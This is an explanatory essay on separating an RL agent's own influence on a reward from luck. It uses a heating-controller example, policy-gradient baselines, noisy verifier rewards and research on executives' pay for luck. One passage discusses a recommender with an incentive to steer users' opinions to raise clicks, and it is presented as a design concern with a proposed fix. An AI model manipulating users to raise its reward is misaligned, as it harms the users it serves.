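# Rewarding AI systems for what they can influence: excluding, normalising and decomposing outcomes driven by external conditions

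## What does it mean for an AI system to influence an indicator?

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which the system acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and changes its behaviour to score higher. The score often comes from a real-world outcome, such as the electricity a building used, the share of programming tasks solved, or the number of customers who stayed with a service. Such outcomes depend partly on what the system did and partly on things it did not influence, such as a cold week, a hard batch of tasks or a server crash. A score that mixes the two can credit a system for good weather and penalise it for bad. Engineers have several ways of separating them, and all of them depend on some account of what it means for a system to influence an outcome.

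A *policy* is the rule by which the system picks an action from what it observes. In modern systems it is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. After an action the system receives a *reward*, and the total reward over one run is the *return*, though many set-ups give less weight to later rewards. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) defines the aim of training as finding the policy with the highest expected return, where "expected" means averaged over everything that might happen, both in the policy's own choices and in its surroundings. An *indicator* is the measured quantity that people use to compute the reward or to judge the finished system. For example, energy use is an indicator, and minus the energy use is one possible reward based on it.

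### A heating controller

Suppose a controller runs the heating of one building. Weather makes the building's daily energy use vary with a standard deviation of 60 kWh, which is roughly how far a typical day lies from the average. All other causes together, such as open doors, visitors and meter errors, contribute a standard deviation of 10 kWh. A better policy than the current one would save 10 kWh a day and keep the rooms equally comfortable.

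The figures in the example are invented, but the set-up is close to published work. *Data-driven control of micro-climate in buildings* (2020) models a building with a single heater that is either on or off, and classes the outdoor temperature as an "exogenous state". Exogenous conditions affect the outcome but are not affected by the system's actions. The paper's performance measure penalises energy use, departures from the desired temperature and switching. Without the temperature penalty, the best policy would be to leave the heater off, which is why the example holds comfort equal.

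Engineers have also run such systems in real buildings. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) describe a controller that DeepMind, Google and the building-management firm Trane tested on the chiller plants of two facilities. These plants cool the water used for air conditioning. The reward was the negative of the energy the plant consumed in each five-minute step. Luo and colleagues note that a change in the weather or in the building's load (the heat the plant has to remove) alters that number a good deal, whichever controller is used.

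For the heating controller, *excluding* would mean leaving energy use caused by the weather out of the reward. *Normalising* would mean comparing each day's energy use with the use expected in that day's weather. *Decomposing* would mean splitting each day's energy use into an amount due to the controller, an amount due to the weather and a remainder.

Normalising is already routine in building management, but the word covers two calculations. ENERGY STAR's *Climate and Weather* (2023), a technical reference for an American rating programme, describes a score based on a prediction of energy use from the weather the building actually had, so the prediction rises in a very hot year. BEDES's *Weather normalized*, an entry in a data dictionary for building energy, defines the term as the value one would expect if 30-year average weather replaced this year's, which means adjusting the measurement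 rather than the prediction.

### Influence as a difference between policies

A system influences an indicator if changing its policy, with all else held fixed, changes the probability distribution of that indicator. In symbols, the system has at least two possible policies π and π′ for which

P(indicator | do(π)) ≠ P(indicator | do(π′)).

The "do" marks an intervention, meaning that someone installs the policy rather than just observing how the system happened to behave. "All else held fixed" means the same building, equipment and climate. The weather on each day can differ, because the comparison is between the whole range of days that each policy would produce. A policy can also influence an indicator without changing its average. For example, a schedule that spreads the heating more evenly over the week might cut the peaks but leave mean daily use unchanged.

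*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) formally represents a decision problem as a causal influence diagram, with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects and special nodes for the system's decision and the utility it maximises. If no chain of arrows leads from the decision to a variable, that variable has the same distribution under every policy. Outdoor temperature is one example. The controller can influence energy use, which has arrows leading to it from both the weather and the controller's settings.

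Influence needs to be tested by intervention because a building's logs, even years of them, can mislead in a predictable way. A heating system works hardest on the coldest days, so its records show high output alongside rooms no warmer than usual, and a naive reader might conclude that heating has no effect. Luo and colleagues had a similar problem. Their historical data came from a rule-based controller that had chosen many of the same settings throughout. A neural network trained on those data to predict energy use often made no use of the settings and still fitted the data well from the state of the plant alone. Judged by that model, the settings would have had no influence, but changing them in live trials produced energy savings of about 9% and 13%.

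Under the definition, a system either influences an indicator or does not, and almost any indicator it touches will qualify. In practice, it matters how much the system shifts the indicator's distribution. The diagrams don't show how much, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results cannot compare the strength of different incentives, so one needs numbers. If the two sources of variation in the heating example are independent, the overall standard deviation is √(60² + 10²), or about 61 kWh, and the better policy's 10 kWh saving is about a sixth of that. If one day is drawn at random under each policy and the variation is bell-shaped, the better policy shows the lower energy use only about 55% of the time. If both days had the same weather, the figure would be about 76%, because differences in weather would no longer obscure the same 10 kWh effect.

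These figures don't measure shares of responsibility. Weather accounts for 97% of the day-to-day variance, but a controller that runs the same schedule every day contributes no variance, and replacing it would still change every day's energy use. The size of the controller's influence also depends on which policies we compare. Switching the heating off for the winter would reduce energy use far more than a mild spell does, but policies that keep people warm can reduce it much less.

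The influence also varies from day to day. In Luo and colleagues' trials, the savings over Trane's controllers were larger in cooler weather and at lower load. One explanation they suggest is that equipment running near full capacity leaves less for the controller to decide. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classes this evidence as two live field experiments, short of a broad and durable rollout. The exact pattern may therefore be specific to those plants, but the general point that influence varies with conditions hardly depends on it.

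### Three kinds of condition

How one should handle an external condition depends on how it combines with the system's actions to affect the indicator. The literature has no agreed taxonomy for this, but a rough division into three types is enough for most purposes.

Some conditions shift the result of every action by the same amount. The physics of a heated room comes close to this. In the simplest model that Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, give for a zone of a building, the temperature changes with the heat that passes through the walls, the heat from the plant, the heat from people and appliances, and the sun. If the controller keeps the room at a steady temperature, these must balance, and so

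heating needed = (indoor temperature − outdoor temperature) / R − internal gains − solar gains,

where R is the resistance of the walls to heat flow. The controller sets the indoor temperature and the weather sets the outdoor one, and the two enter as separate terms. Lowering the indoor temperature by one degree saves 1/R whether the day is freezing or merely chilly. Subtracting the weather's terms from the result therefore loses no information about the controller. The separation does have limits. On a bright day when sun and people warm the room by themselves, the heating needed is zero and no setting saves anything. With a heat pump, whose efficiency falls in the cold, the same degree saves more electricity on a colder day. The running example assumes the clean case, 10 kWh a day in all weathers.

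Other conditions change which action is best. Luo and colleagues plotted the power their chillers used against the building's cooling load, for hours when the wet-bulb temperature (a measure that combines heat and humidity) was between 55 and 60 °F. Running two chillers took more energy than running one at a load of around 200 tons (a ton is about 3.5 kW of cooling) but less at 800 tons, so the better choice depends on the load. Everitt and colleagues call an observation *material* if hiding it from the system lowers the best performance the system could attain, and load is material here.

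It is easy to go wrong at this point, because "ignore the load" can mean two things. One can subtract from the reward the energy a plant ordinarily uses at 800 tons, so that busy days do not count against the controller. One cannot hide the 800 tons from the controller without making it worse at its job. A condition may be pure luck as far as the score goes and indispensable as an input. (Some conditions fall in between, changing how much a good choice saves without changing which choice is good. Cool weather may have been one of these in the chiller trials.)

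The remaining conditions are those the system can select or alter. People often treat these as external, though strictly they are not. Everitt and colleagues use the example of a recommender that picks posts for a user so as to maximise clicks. The opinions the user arrives with are external because the recommender cannot change them, even though controlling them might be useful. The opinions the user holds after reading the posts lie on a causal path from the recommender's decision to the clicks, and Everitt and colleagues prove that an incentive to steer a variable can arise only where there is such a path. A more emotional user may be easier to predict, for instance, so posts that stir up strong feeling could raise the click rate. In that case, correcting the click rate for "the kind of users the system happened to get" would attribute to luck the effect the designers were worried about.

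Heating has milder versions of the same problem. *Go Beyond Black-box Policies* (2024) lists occupancy beside the weather among the "disturbances", defined as variables that do not depend on the control action. That seems fair over a single day, but over a whole winter in an underheated office, some people will start working from home, and the low energy bill will partly reflect their absence. Naug, Quiñones-Grueiro and Biswas (2020), in *A Relearning Approach to Reinforcement Learning for Control of Smart Buildings*, name stuck valves, failed pumps, abrupt weather and crowded events as reasons why a building's behaviour changes under a controller. A pump failure is usually bad luck, but a controller that switches the pump on and off every few minutes can wear it out. It is harder to spot when a controller selects its conditions than when it alters them. A controller that can hand over to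 manual operation on the coldest mornings has no effect on the weather, but it determines which weather appears in its record.

A system influences a condition if a different policy, over the relevant period, would have changed the distribution of that condition among the cases on which the system is scored. We cannot decide this from the type of condition alone, such as whether it involves weather or people.

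### The policy-gradient update

A policy that learns from rewards needs a rule for turning a return into a change of parameters. The simplest such rule, an algorithm called REINFORCE, is the ancestor of many later methods. Write θ for the parameters, π(a | s) for the probability that the policy takes action a in situation s, and G for the return that followed. The update is

θ ← θ + η · G · ∇ log π(a | s).

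Here η is a small step size, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make action a more probable. A large positive return moves the policy strongly towards the action just taken, and a negative return moves it away. As Murphy sets out, the update for a run with many actions sums one term per action, and G in each term includes only the rewards that came after that action.

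With minus the energy use as reward, every return is negative. The heating controller therefore moves away from whatever it did, each day, and moves furthest on cold days. It still learns, because on average it moves away from the worse action slightly harder. But this is a roundabout way to find 10 kWh, and the standard repair is to subtract a *baseline* b(s), typically the return one would expect in that situation:

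θ ← θ + η · (G − b(s)) · ∇ log π(a | s).

One might worry that the subtraction alters what the system learns. It does not, on average, so long as b does not depend on the action. The extra term, averaged over the actions the policy might take, is

Σₐ π(a | s) · b(s) · ∇ log π(a | s) = b(s) · Σₐ ∇π(a | s) = b(s) · ∇ Σₐ π(a | s) = b(s) · ∇1 = 0.

The first step uses the identity ∇ log π = ∇π / π. The last step holds because the action probabilities sum to 1 for all parameter values, so the gradient of their sum is zero.

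Suppose the controller picks the old or the better schedule with equal probability each morning, and that on an average day the old one uses 300 kWh and the better one 290 kWh. The return is the negative of the energy used, and the policy has a single parameter, with ∇ log π equal to +½ for the better schedule and −½ for the old one. Leaving out the step size, the update is −290 × ½ = −145 after the better schedule and −300 × −½ = +150 after the old one, an average of +2.5 in favour of the better schedule. Subtracting a baseline of −295 changes the returns to +5 and −5, so the update is +2.5 in both cases. The average is the same, but the update no longer varies with the schedule picked. On a cold day that adds 60 kWh to both schedules, the updates without a baseline are −175 and +180. A baseline of −355, which accounts for the cold, brings both back to +2.5.

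*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) states that a baseline affects only the variance of the estimated gradient, and *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that the baseline may itself be random. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026), which deals with language models, has the most useful version of the condition, requiring the baseline to be statistically independent of the response given the prompt. The average score of a model's other attempts at the same prompt can therefore serve as a baseline. The heating controller's baseline can also use the day's actual weather, even though nobody knew it when the controller chose its schedule, because the schedule had no effect on the weather. It cannot use the day's indoor temperature, because the schedule affects that.

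When b(s) is the expected return under the current policy, G − b(s) estimates the action's *advantage*, which is how much better that action is, on average, than what the policy usually does in the same situation.

### Adjusting the reward and adjusting the update

A designer can remove the weather's effect by adjusting either the update or the reward. Adjusting the update with a baseline changes how the learning rule estimates its next step, but not the quantity the system is trained to maximise. Adjusting the reward changes that quantity and may change the best policy, depending on the adjustment.

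Subtracting a baseline from the reward preserves the ranking of policies if the baseline has the same distribution under every policy, because every policy's expected return then shifts by the same amount. *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) builds a formal split of states and rewards on this idea. Dividing by a baseline can change the ranking. Suppose half the days of a winter normally take 200 kWh and half take 400, and the same schedule must be used on all of them. Schedule A saves 12 kWh on each mild day and nothing on cold days. Schedule B saves 20 kWh on each cold day and nothing on mild days. B saves more energy, an average of 10 kWh a day against 6 for A. But if the reward is the saving as a percentage of expected use, A earns 6% on mild days and B earns only 5% on cold days, so training will favour A. The designers may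 have wanted this, but more likely they meant to remove the effect of the weather and changed the goal by accident.

This does not mean that a baseline is always preferable. A baseline helps during training, but if the building's owner later judges the controller by its raw energy bill, that figure still includes the effect of the weather. In other cases, the objective itself is at fault. To stop their recommender from gaining reward by changing people's opinions, Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding it for the clicks that a separately trained model of the user's preferences would predict, instead of the clicks it actually gets. A baseline could not achieve this, because it leaves the objective and the incentive to manipulate unchanged. Even the changed reward works only if the model predicts what the *original* user would have clicked on. To exclude the effect of earlier posts, Everitt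 and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would receive if offered individually.

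## What does it cost to reward a system for luck?

Mild weather raises a heating controller's reward by the same amount whatever schedule it follows, so over enough winters the effect evens out and does not teach the controller the wrong schedule. Until then, the weather makes the controller's own effect hard to measure. Engineers comparing controllers will sometimes prefer one because it ran during good weather, and the training algorithm will sometimes reinforce a schedule for the same reason.

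### How many days a comparison takes

Suppose the building's owner runs the current policy for n days and the better one for another n days, then compares average daily energy use. If the days are independent and each has variance σ², each average has variance σ²/n and the difference between the averages has variance 2σ²/n. The square root of that last figure is the standard error, the typical size of the error in the comparison. A common rule of thumb takes a difference seriously once it reaches two standard errors. For the 10 kWh saving to be that large,

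10 = 2 · √(2σ²/n), and so n = 0.08 · σ².

Raw energy use has a variance of 60² + 10² = 3,700, so the comparison requires 296 days under each policy. With the weather removed, the variance is 100 and 8 days are enough. This 37-fold reduction equals the ratio of the variances, so it would be the same for a saving of any size.

Both figures are lenient. At these lengths the true saving equals two standard errors, but the measured saving will fall below that threshold about half the time. An owner who wants an 80% chance of reaching it needs roughly twice as many days. Cold spells also last for several days, so seven consecutive days carry less information than seven independent ones. Even the lenient figure for the raw comparison is nearly 600 days of heating weather, or several winters, and the building and its occupants are unlikely to stay the same for that long.

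Weather correction in real buildings removes less of the variance than the example assumes. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) tested a reinforcement learning controller and a model predictive controller, which plans ahead with a model of the building, in an occupied house in Indiana. After filtering, they had 23 days of data for each and 65 days of ordinary thermostat operation. A linear fit to outdoor temperature explained at least 82% of the variance in daily energy use under every controller. If a correction left 18% of the variance in the running example, each policy would need 53 days instead of 8.

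The results in the Indiana house were about as uncertain as this suggests. After correction for the weather, the learned controller saved 20.9% compared with the thermostat (95% confidence interval 2.6% to 38.4%), and the planning controller saved 18.1% (4.4% to 30.9%). Each probably saved something, but Mulayim and colleagues could not rank the two (p = 0.80). Many trials are shorter still. Of the 12 field studies that *Field demonstration of predictive heating control for an all-electric house* (2024) reviews, only five lasted more than two weeks and four lasted less than one week. Reported savings ranged from 2% to 50%. Buildings, climates and methods differed a good deal, but I expect some of that spread was due to weather.

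### Picking the luckiest candidate

Developers often compare many candidates and keep the one with the best score. Suppose ten controllers are equally good and the owner tests each on a separate 30 days. The standard error of each controller's average is 60.8/√30, or 11.1 kWh. The highest of ten independent draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-scoring controller will appear about 17 kWh a day better than it is, which is more than the 10 kWh the owner hoped to find. Removing the effect of weather reduces the standard error to 1.8 kWh and the false gain to 2.8 kWh.

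Smith and Winkler (2006) analysed this effect for decisions in general in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their example, quoted in the online entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate is unbiased with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates still averages 0.85. For 30 options, *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives a figure of around two standard deviations. The problem is milder when the options' true values differ, because the best option is then more likely to have the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to their paper revised the simulated figures but kept that conclusion.

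*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) traces the traditional form of this overestimate to choosing a policy and evaluating it on the same data. An owner can easily avoid it by retesting the winning controller on fresh days, which gives an unbiased estimate of its energy use. But the retest comes after the choice, so it can show that the winner is ordinary without identifying the better controller that was discarded. If one of the ten controllers saves 10 kWh a day and the other nine are equal, the better one gets the top raw score in the first round only about 31% of the time. With the weather removed, it comes out on top more than 99% of the time.

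Picking top scorers also favours candidates with variable results. Suppose ten controllers are equally good, but five have a standard error of 5 kWh in their average savings and the other five have one of 15 kWh, perhaps because their savings swing more from day to day. One of the variable five will come first about 87% of the time, because they are much more likely to get extremely high scores. They are just as likely to get extremely low ones, but only the top scorer is picked. Even if the variable controllers use 5 kWh a day more on average, one of them will still come first about 73% of the time.

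The same selection happens within a single training run when developers keep the version with the highest test score. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained the language model Qwen3 8B to write short programs. Across four runs with accurate rewards, the best version from each run scored 0.900 on average and the last scored 0.884. Some of that gap may be a real decline late in training, but the highest of many noisy scores would exceed the typical score even if the model had stopped changing.

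### Learning from coincidences

A learning algorithm makes a similar mistake at every step, because it strengthens whatever action preceded a good result. The heating controller, for example, has two schedules and a fixed baseline of −295 that is not adjusted for the day's weather. On a day cold enough to add 60 kWh, the better schedule uses 350 kWh and its return is 55 below the baseline, so the update pushes the policy away from that schedule by 27.5. On a day mild enough to save 60 kWh, the old schedule's return is 55 above the baseline, so the update pushes the policy towards it by the same amount.

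On average the update still favours the better schedule by 2.5, but its daily standard deviation is about 30. If the steps are small, the updates over 30 days add up to an average of 75 in favour of the better schedule, with a standard deviation of about 167. The policy then has about a one in three chance of ending the month favouring the worse schedule. A baseline that accounts for the weather cuts the daily standard deviation to 5 and that chance to about 0.3%.

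*Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (2025) reports an experiment close to this additive case. A pre-trained agent used rewards to work out which task it faced, and the researchers added random, zero-mean noise to those rewards, which lay between −1 and 1. The agent converged more slowly as the noise grew. When the noise was ten times the size of the reward, progress was still slow after some tuning.

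The fullest recent experiment concerns programming. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, trained the language model Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python tasks, with unit tests to determine whether each program was correct. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model makes several attempts at each task, here eight. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Rad and colleagues then corrupted the rewards at random, so that some correct programs earned nothing and some incorrect ones earned a reward. They summarise the damage as

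J = P(reward | correct) − P(reward | incorrect),

which is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for a checker whose verdicts are pure luck. They ran each setting five times for 1,410 training steps and measured the share of 594 held-out tasks that the model solved at the first attempt. The untrained model solved about 12.8%.

| Correct programs rewarded | Incorrect programs rewarded | J | Solved after training |
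|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

With the same amount of training, then, the gain shrank from 8 points to between 2 and 3 as J fell to 0.3. (The last row is no longer a case of luck, because the checker there slightly favours wrong programs.) The theory in the paper explains the slowdown. The average advantage of a correct program over an incorrect one is J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and the share p of incorrect attempts changes at the rate

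dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)².

The formula also suggests why the two settings with J = 0.3 differ. A larger σ means a smaller push towards correct programs. When the model solves about one task in eight, σ is about 0.44 if the checker accepts 70% of the wrong programs, but about 0.19 if it rejects 70% of the correct ones.

Random errors of this kind affect each attempt separately, whereas bad weather or a broken test server may affect all the attempts at a task together. Plesner and colleagues compared the two patterns at an error rate of 10%. Qwen3 8B finished at 0.883 when errors reversed every test result for a whole group of attempts, almost the same as the 0.884 it reached with accurate rewards. It finished at 0.863 when errors reversed all the results of single attempts. Reversing a whole group's rewards exactly reverses that group's update, so with 10% of groups reversed, the average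 update keeps 80% of its size. Errors in single attempts also distort the comparison within the group. The evidence for the difference is thin, since the single-attempt figure comes from only two runs. A condition that added the same amount to every attempt's reward would do no harm here, because subtracting the group's average would cancel it. The heating controller cannot cancel the weather this way, because it cannot repeat the same day to produce a group of attempts.

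Rewarding a system purely for luck can still change it. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded language models on the toss of a fair coin, whatever they answered, so the rewards pushed the models in no particular direction on average. One 8-billion-parameter model still rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on a mathematics test within 100 steps, then deteriorated sharply around step 150 as its updates grew out of control. Another model, trained on harder problems, fluctuated with little improvement. Earlier work attributed such gains to a limit on the size of updates, or to test questions the models had already memorised, but Chen and colleagues argue that neither explanation is sufficient. Whatever the cause, a rising score during training is weak evidence that the reward contained useful information.

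### The objection from unlimited data

The main objection to this is that luck averages out, since a reward term that no action affects leaves the ranking of policies by expected return unchanged. Rad and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for their random errors. In their equation, p falls towards zero whenever J is positive, so noise changes the rate of learning but not its "fate". Halving J roughly doubles the number of steps. On this view, luck increases the amount of data needed, and a developer with a fast simulator may prefer to generate more data rather than build a correction that could itself be wrong.

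I think the objection is right that rewarding luck need not corrupt what the system is trying to achieve, so the principle can't be defended on that ground. How reassuring this is depends on how much data is available. A simulator can produce another thousand winters overnight, but a real building goes through only one a year. Rad and colleagues stopped after two passes through their tasks and take no position on where the noisy runs would have ended. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) find that random errors mostly slow learning but also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed. Tolerance for errors also varies widely. In one study they cover, a Qwen model scored 72.0% on a mathematics test with rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards, while a Llama model's performance collapsed at 30%.

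More data helps only if the luck is drawn independently each time. A wrong entry in an answer key gives the same wrong reward every time the question comes up, so repetition reinforces the error. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that some reports of robustness to wrong labels relied on supposedly wrong labels that were often right, while others relied on random errors, which differ from the errors made by the fixed rules that usually check answers.

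The learner also has to keep trying the alternatives. A policy that strongly favours one action rarely tries the others, so it collects little evidence that could correct it. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) calls this "committal" behaviour and shows that some policy-gradient learners can settle permanently on an inferior action. If a mild fortnight leaves the heating controller choosing the old schedule 95% of the time, it will try the better one about once in 20 days. Reducing the noise does not always prevent this. For one type of learner, the paper shows that even the baseline with the lowest variance can allow convergence to the wrong action, while certain larger baselines prevent it. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) finds that using the policy's expected reward as the baseline can ensure convergence to the best policy, apparently because the learner then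 commits to an action less quickly.

Selecting among candidates is also a problem of limited data, but this is easy to overlook because the total can seem ample. If ten controllers are tested for 30 days each, the winner's score is based on only 30 of the 300 days. Longer tests reduce the false gain, but developers may use a larger testing budget to try more candidates instead, which makes the highest score more extreme.

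The objection fails even with unlimited data when the objective is sensitive to risk. Suppose the owner pays a penalty on every day that energy use exceeds 300 kWh. In constant weather, schedule A uses 290 kWh every day and never incurs the penalty. Schedule B uses 270 or 306 kWh with equal probability, an average of 288, and incurs it half the time. If weather adds normally distributed variation with a standard deviation of 60 kWh, A exceeds the limit on 43.4% of days and B on 42.4%, so B becomes the better choice even though neither schedule affects the weather. *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2018) proves the stronger result that whenever one option has a higher average than another, some independent noise makes it at least as likely to exceed *every* threshold. That noise needs unusually frequent extreme values, which ordinary weather may not have, but the example shows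 that ordinary weather can change the ranking at a single limit.

If the owner pays the penalty on actual energy use, removing the weather from the reward would train the controller to follow the wrong schedule. It is better to leave the penalty as it is and use a weather-based baseline to reduce noise in the updates. A similar problem arises when a schedule offsets the effect of the weather. Saving 20 kWh on cold days and nothing on mild ones can yield the same average as saving 10 kWh every day, but with a steadier bill, so an owner who dislikes large bills should prefer it. Yet if the reward subtracts the energy expected in each day's weather, that schedule appears more variable than the one that saves 10 kWh every day.

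## What does research on managers' pay say about outcomes they cannot control?

A company's profit depends partly on its managers and partly on conditions they cannot control, such as oil prices, exchange rates and the state of the economy. Accountants and economists have long argued about whether managers' pay should reflect those conditions, and they have tested their theories on the pay records of hundreds of companies.

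### Controllability and informativeness

Under accounting's *controllability principle*, superiors should hold subordinates responsible only for outcomes and events the subordinates can control (Gay, Jackson and colleagues, 2024, *Superior-Subordinate Divergence in Controllability Judgments*). The usual argument for the principle is that less controllable measures reduce motivation and cause stress. Goizueta Business School's *Managers’ performance measures and their work behavior*, which describes a survey of 432 managers, reports an argument that such measures can also have benefits. The principle is also hard to apply. In four experiments, Gay and colleagues found evidence that superiors and subordinates can disagree about what is controllable even when the actual degree of control is the same.

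Taken literally, the rule discards useful information. It would exclude outdoor temperature from the formula that scores the controller, because no controller can affect the temperature. But suppose the building used 350 kWh on a day when the cold added 60 kWh. In that cold, the building would average 360 kWh under the old schedule and 350 kWh under the better one, so the day's figure is about 1.65 times as likely under the better schedule. Ignoring the temperature would reverse that conclusion, because a high figure is slightly more likely under the old schedule when the weather is unknown.

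The economist Bengt Holmström gave the general rule in 1979, and Steven Shavell published a version in the same year. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture, states this *informativeness principle* as follows. If a contract already depends on a result x, an additional signal y is valuable if and only if it carries further information about what the agent did, given x. The signal is worthless when the probabilities factor as

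f(x, y | e) = g(x | e) · h(y | x),

where e is the agent's choice of effort or action. The last factor does not contain e, so once x is known, y is equally likely whatever the agent did.

Outdoor temperature does not factor this way. Among days on which the building used 350 kWh, the weather adds about 58 kWh on average under the better schedule but only about 49 under the old one, because it takes a colder day for the better schedule to use that much. So the controller changes the distribution of temperatures *given* the energy used, even though it cannot change the distribution of temperatures itself. *Explicit and Implicit Incentives for Multiple Agents* (Glover, 2012) describes this as a refinement of the accountants' idea into "conditional controllability", a term it credits to *The Controllability Principle in Responsibility Accounting* (Antle and Demski, 1988).

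The principle also excludes some outcomes that the agent does affect. In Holmström's insurance example, a householder's precautions make a burglary less likely but do not change how much burglars take if they get in. The precautions reduce the expected loss, but an insurer who knows that a burglary happened learns nothing more about them from the amount stolen. The best policy therefore charges a fixed deductible and covers the rest of the loss.

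### The best weight on a signal

The informativeness principle says whether a signal belongs in the formula, but one also needs to know how heavily to count it. Suppose the owner of the heated building has only an imperfect estimate of the weather's effect on each day's energy use. Its error has a standard deviation of 20 kWh and is unrelated to the weather or the controller. If the owner subtracts k times this reading from the energy used, the variance that remains is

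(1 − k)² · 3,600 + k² · 400 + 100.

The first term is the weather the correction misses, the second is the error it brings in, and the third comes from all other causes. A larger k shrinks the first and enlarges the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives

k = 3,600 / (3,600 + 400) = 0.9.

At that weight, the first two terms are 36 and 324, so 360 of the original 3,600 units of weather variance remain. The total variance is 460. By the rule n = 0.08 · σ², the owner needs about 37 days under each policy, compared with 296 for raw energy use and 8 for a perfect correction.

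The comparison would take 40 days if we subtracted the reading in full, so the exact weight makes little difference here, but it matters a good deal when the reading is poor. With an error of 80 kWh, the best weight is 0.36 and the comparison takes about 192 days. If we subtracted that reading in full, the comparison would take 520 days, far longer than with no correction.

In general, the best weight is Cov(x, y) / Var(y), the slope from regressing the result on the signal. Any weight between zero and twice that slope reduces the variance, so a rough estimate is often good enough. A formula written in advance for many different settings is riskier, because the slope may vary between them. Glover reports that when contracts must cover a wide enough variety of settings, it is best to judge each agent individually instead of against others.

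The same slope appears in the theory of pay. Suppose a manager receives a fixed salary plus b times the company's result minus c times an observable piece of luck, such as the oil price. She cannot affect the oil price, so c has no effect on her incentive to work. It affects only how much her pay varies. The owners should therefore choose the c that minimises the variance, which makes c/b equal to the regression slope. Davis and Hausman (2018), in *Are Energy Executives Rewarded For Luck?*, point out that this ratio does not depend on how strongly the manager dislikes risk. (Her dislike of risk does affect b, the overall strength of the incentive.)

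### What companies do

If owners followed this theory, an oil executive would get no raise when the oil price alone increased the company's value. Bertrand and Mullainathan tested this in *Do CEOs Set Their Own Pay?* (2000), using data on the 51 largest American oil companies from 1977 to 1994. They used the oil price to predict each company's performance, which isolated the part due to luck, and measured how the chief executive's pay responded to that part. Pay was about 0.38% higher when shareholder wealth rose 1% from any cause, and about 0.35% higher when the oil price caused the 1% rise.

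The oil price is a good test because no American chief executive sets it. The sharp fall at the end of 1985, for example, followed a change in Saudi policy. But oil is only one industry, so Bertrand and Mullainathan repeated the test on 792 large corporations from 1984 to 1991, measuring luck first by exchange rates and then by average industry performance. Pay again responded to luck about as much as to performance in general. This was true even of salaries and bonuses, which boards can set at their discretion, so options promised years earlier cannot fully explain the result.

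Davis and Hausman found a similar pattern among the five highest-paid executives at each of 78 American oil and gas companies between 1992 and 2016. A 10% rise in the oil price raised the average company's value by 9.9% and was associated with a 1.9% increase in executive pay. When they estimated the effects of rising and falling prices separately, pay rose by about 2% with a 10% price increase but fell by only 0.6% with a 10% decrease.

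Companies removed some of the oil price's effect on managers' pay. Since company value moved almost one for one with the oil price, the best weight on the oil price was about −0.99 times the weight on company value. Davis and Hausman estimated −0.4 times, and concluded that companies were doing about 40% of the best amount of filtering. A weight at 40% of its best value still removes 64% of the variance that the best weight would remove, because variance depends on the square of the exposure that remains.

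These estimates rest on only 25 annual oil prices, because every company faces the same price each year, and adding more executives to the sample would not change that. When Davis and Hausman allowed for a curved trend over time, the estimated increase in pay for a 10% oil-driven rise in company value fell from 1.3% to 0.3%, although the difference was not statistically significant. The broad finding is better supported than any single estimate because the earlier study covered different years and also used exchange rates.

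Bertrand and Mullainathan suspected that some executives were in effect setting their own pay. An executive with a compliant board can take a share of profits whether they were earned or came from luck, but a board that includes a large shareholder should resist. In their data, each additional large shareholder on the board reduced pay for luck by 23% to 33%, depending on the measure of performance, though the lower estimate was not statistically significant. Davis and Hausman also found less pay for luck where boards had fewer insiders, but only one of their four estimates was statistically significant. They caution that companies with independent boards may differ in other ways.

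### Reasons to leave luck in

One reply is that companies compete for managers. When oil is expensive, other companies may offer an oil executive more, so her employer has to raise her pay to keep her, whatever the effect on her incentives. Bertrand and Mullainathan doubted this, partly because a good manager may be worth most in bad times. Davis and Hausman add that oil executives seldom leave the industry, although rival oil companies could still bid for them. There is clearer support for a related explanation, that high oil prices lead companies to expand and buy more of everything, perhaps including executives' time. A 10% oil-driven rise in a company's value was associated with a 1.9% rise in pay, but only 1.3% after allowing for the company's workforce and capital spending. Neither explanation, in its simplest form, accounts for pay rising faster than it falls.

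One argument for keeping outcomes managers cannot control in their pay is that owners want managers to respond to them. An oil executive cannot move the oil price, but she can decide how much to drill before it moves. *Strategic Flexibility and the Optimality of Pay for Sector Performance* (Gopalan, Milbourn and Song, 2010) models a chief executive who can work to forecast how her sector will do and then choose how exposed the company should be to it. In this model, if the owners remove the sector's performance from her pay, she has no reason to do either. Holmström similarly warns that fully filtering oil prices out of oil executives' pay would generally distort investment.

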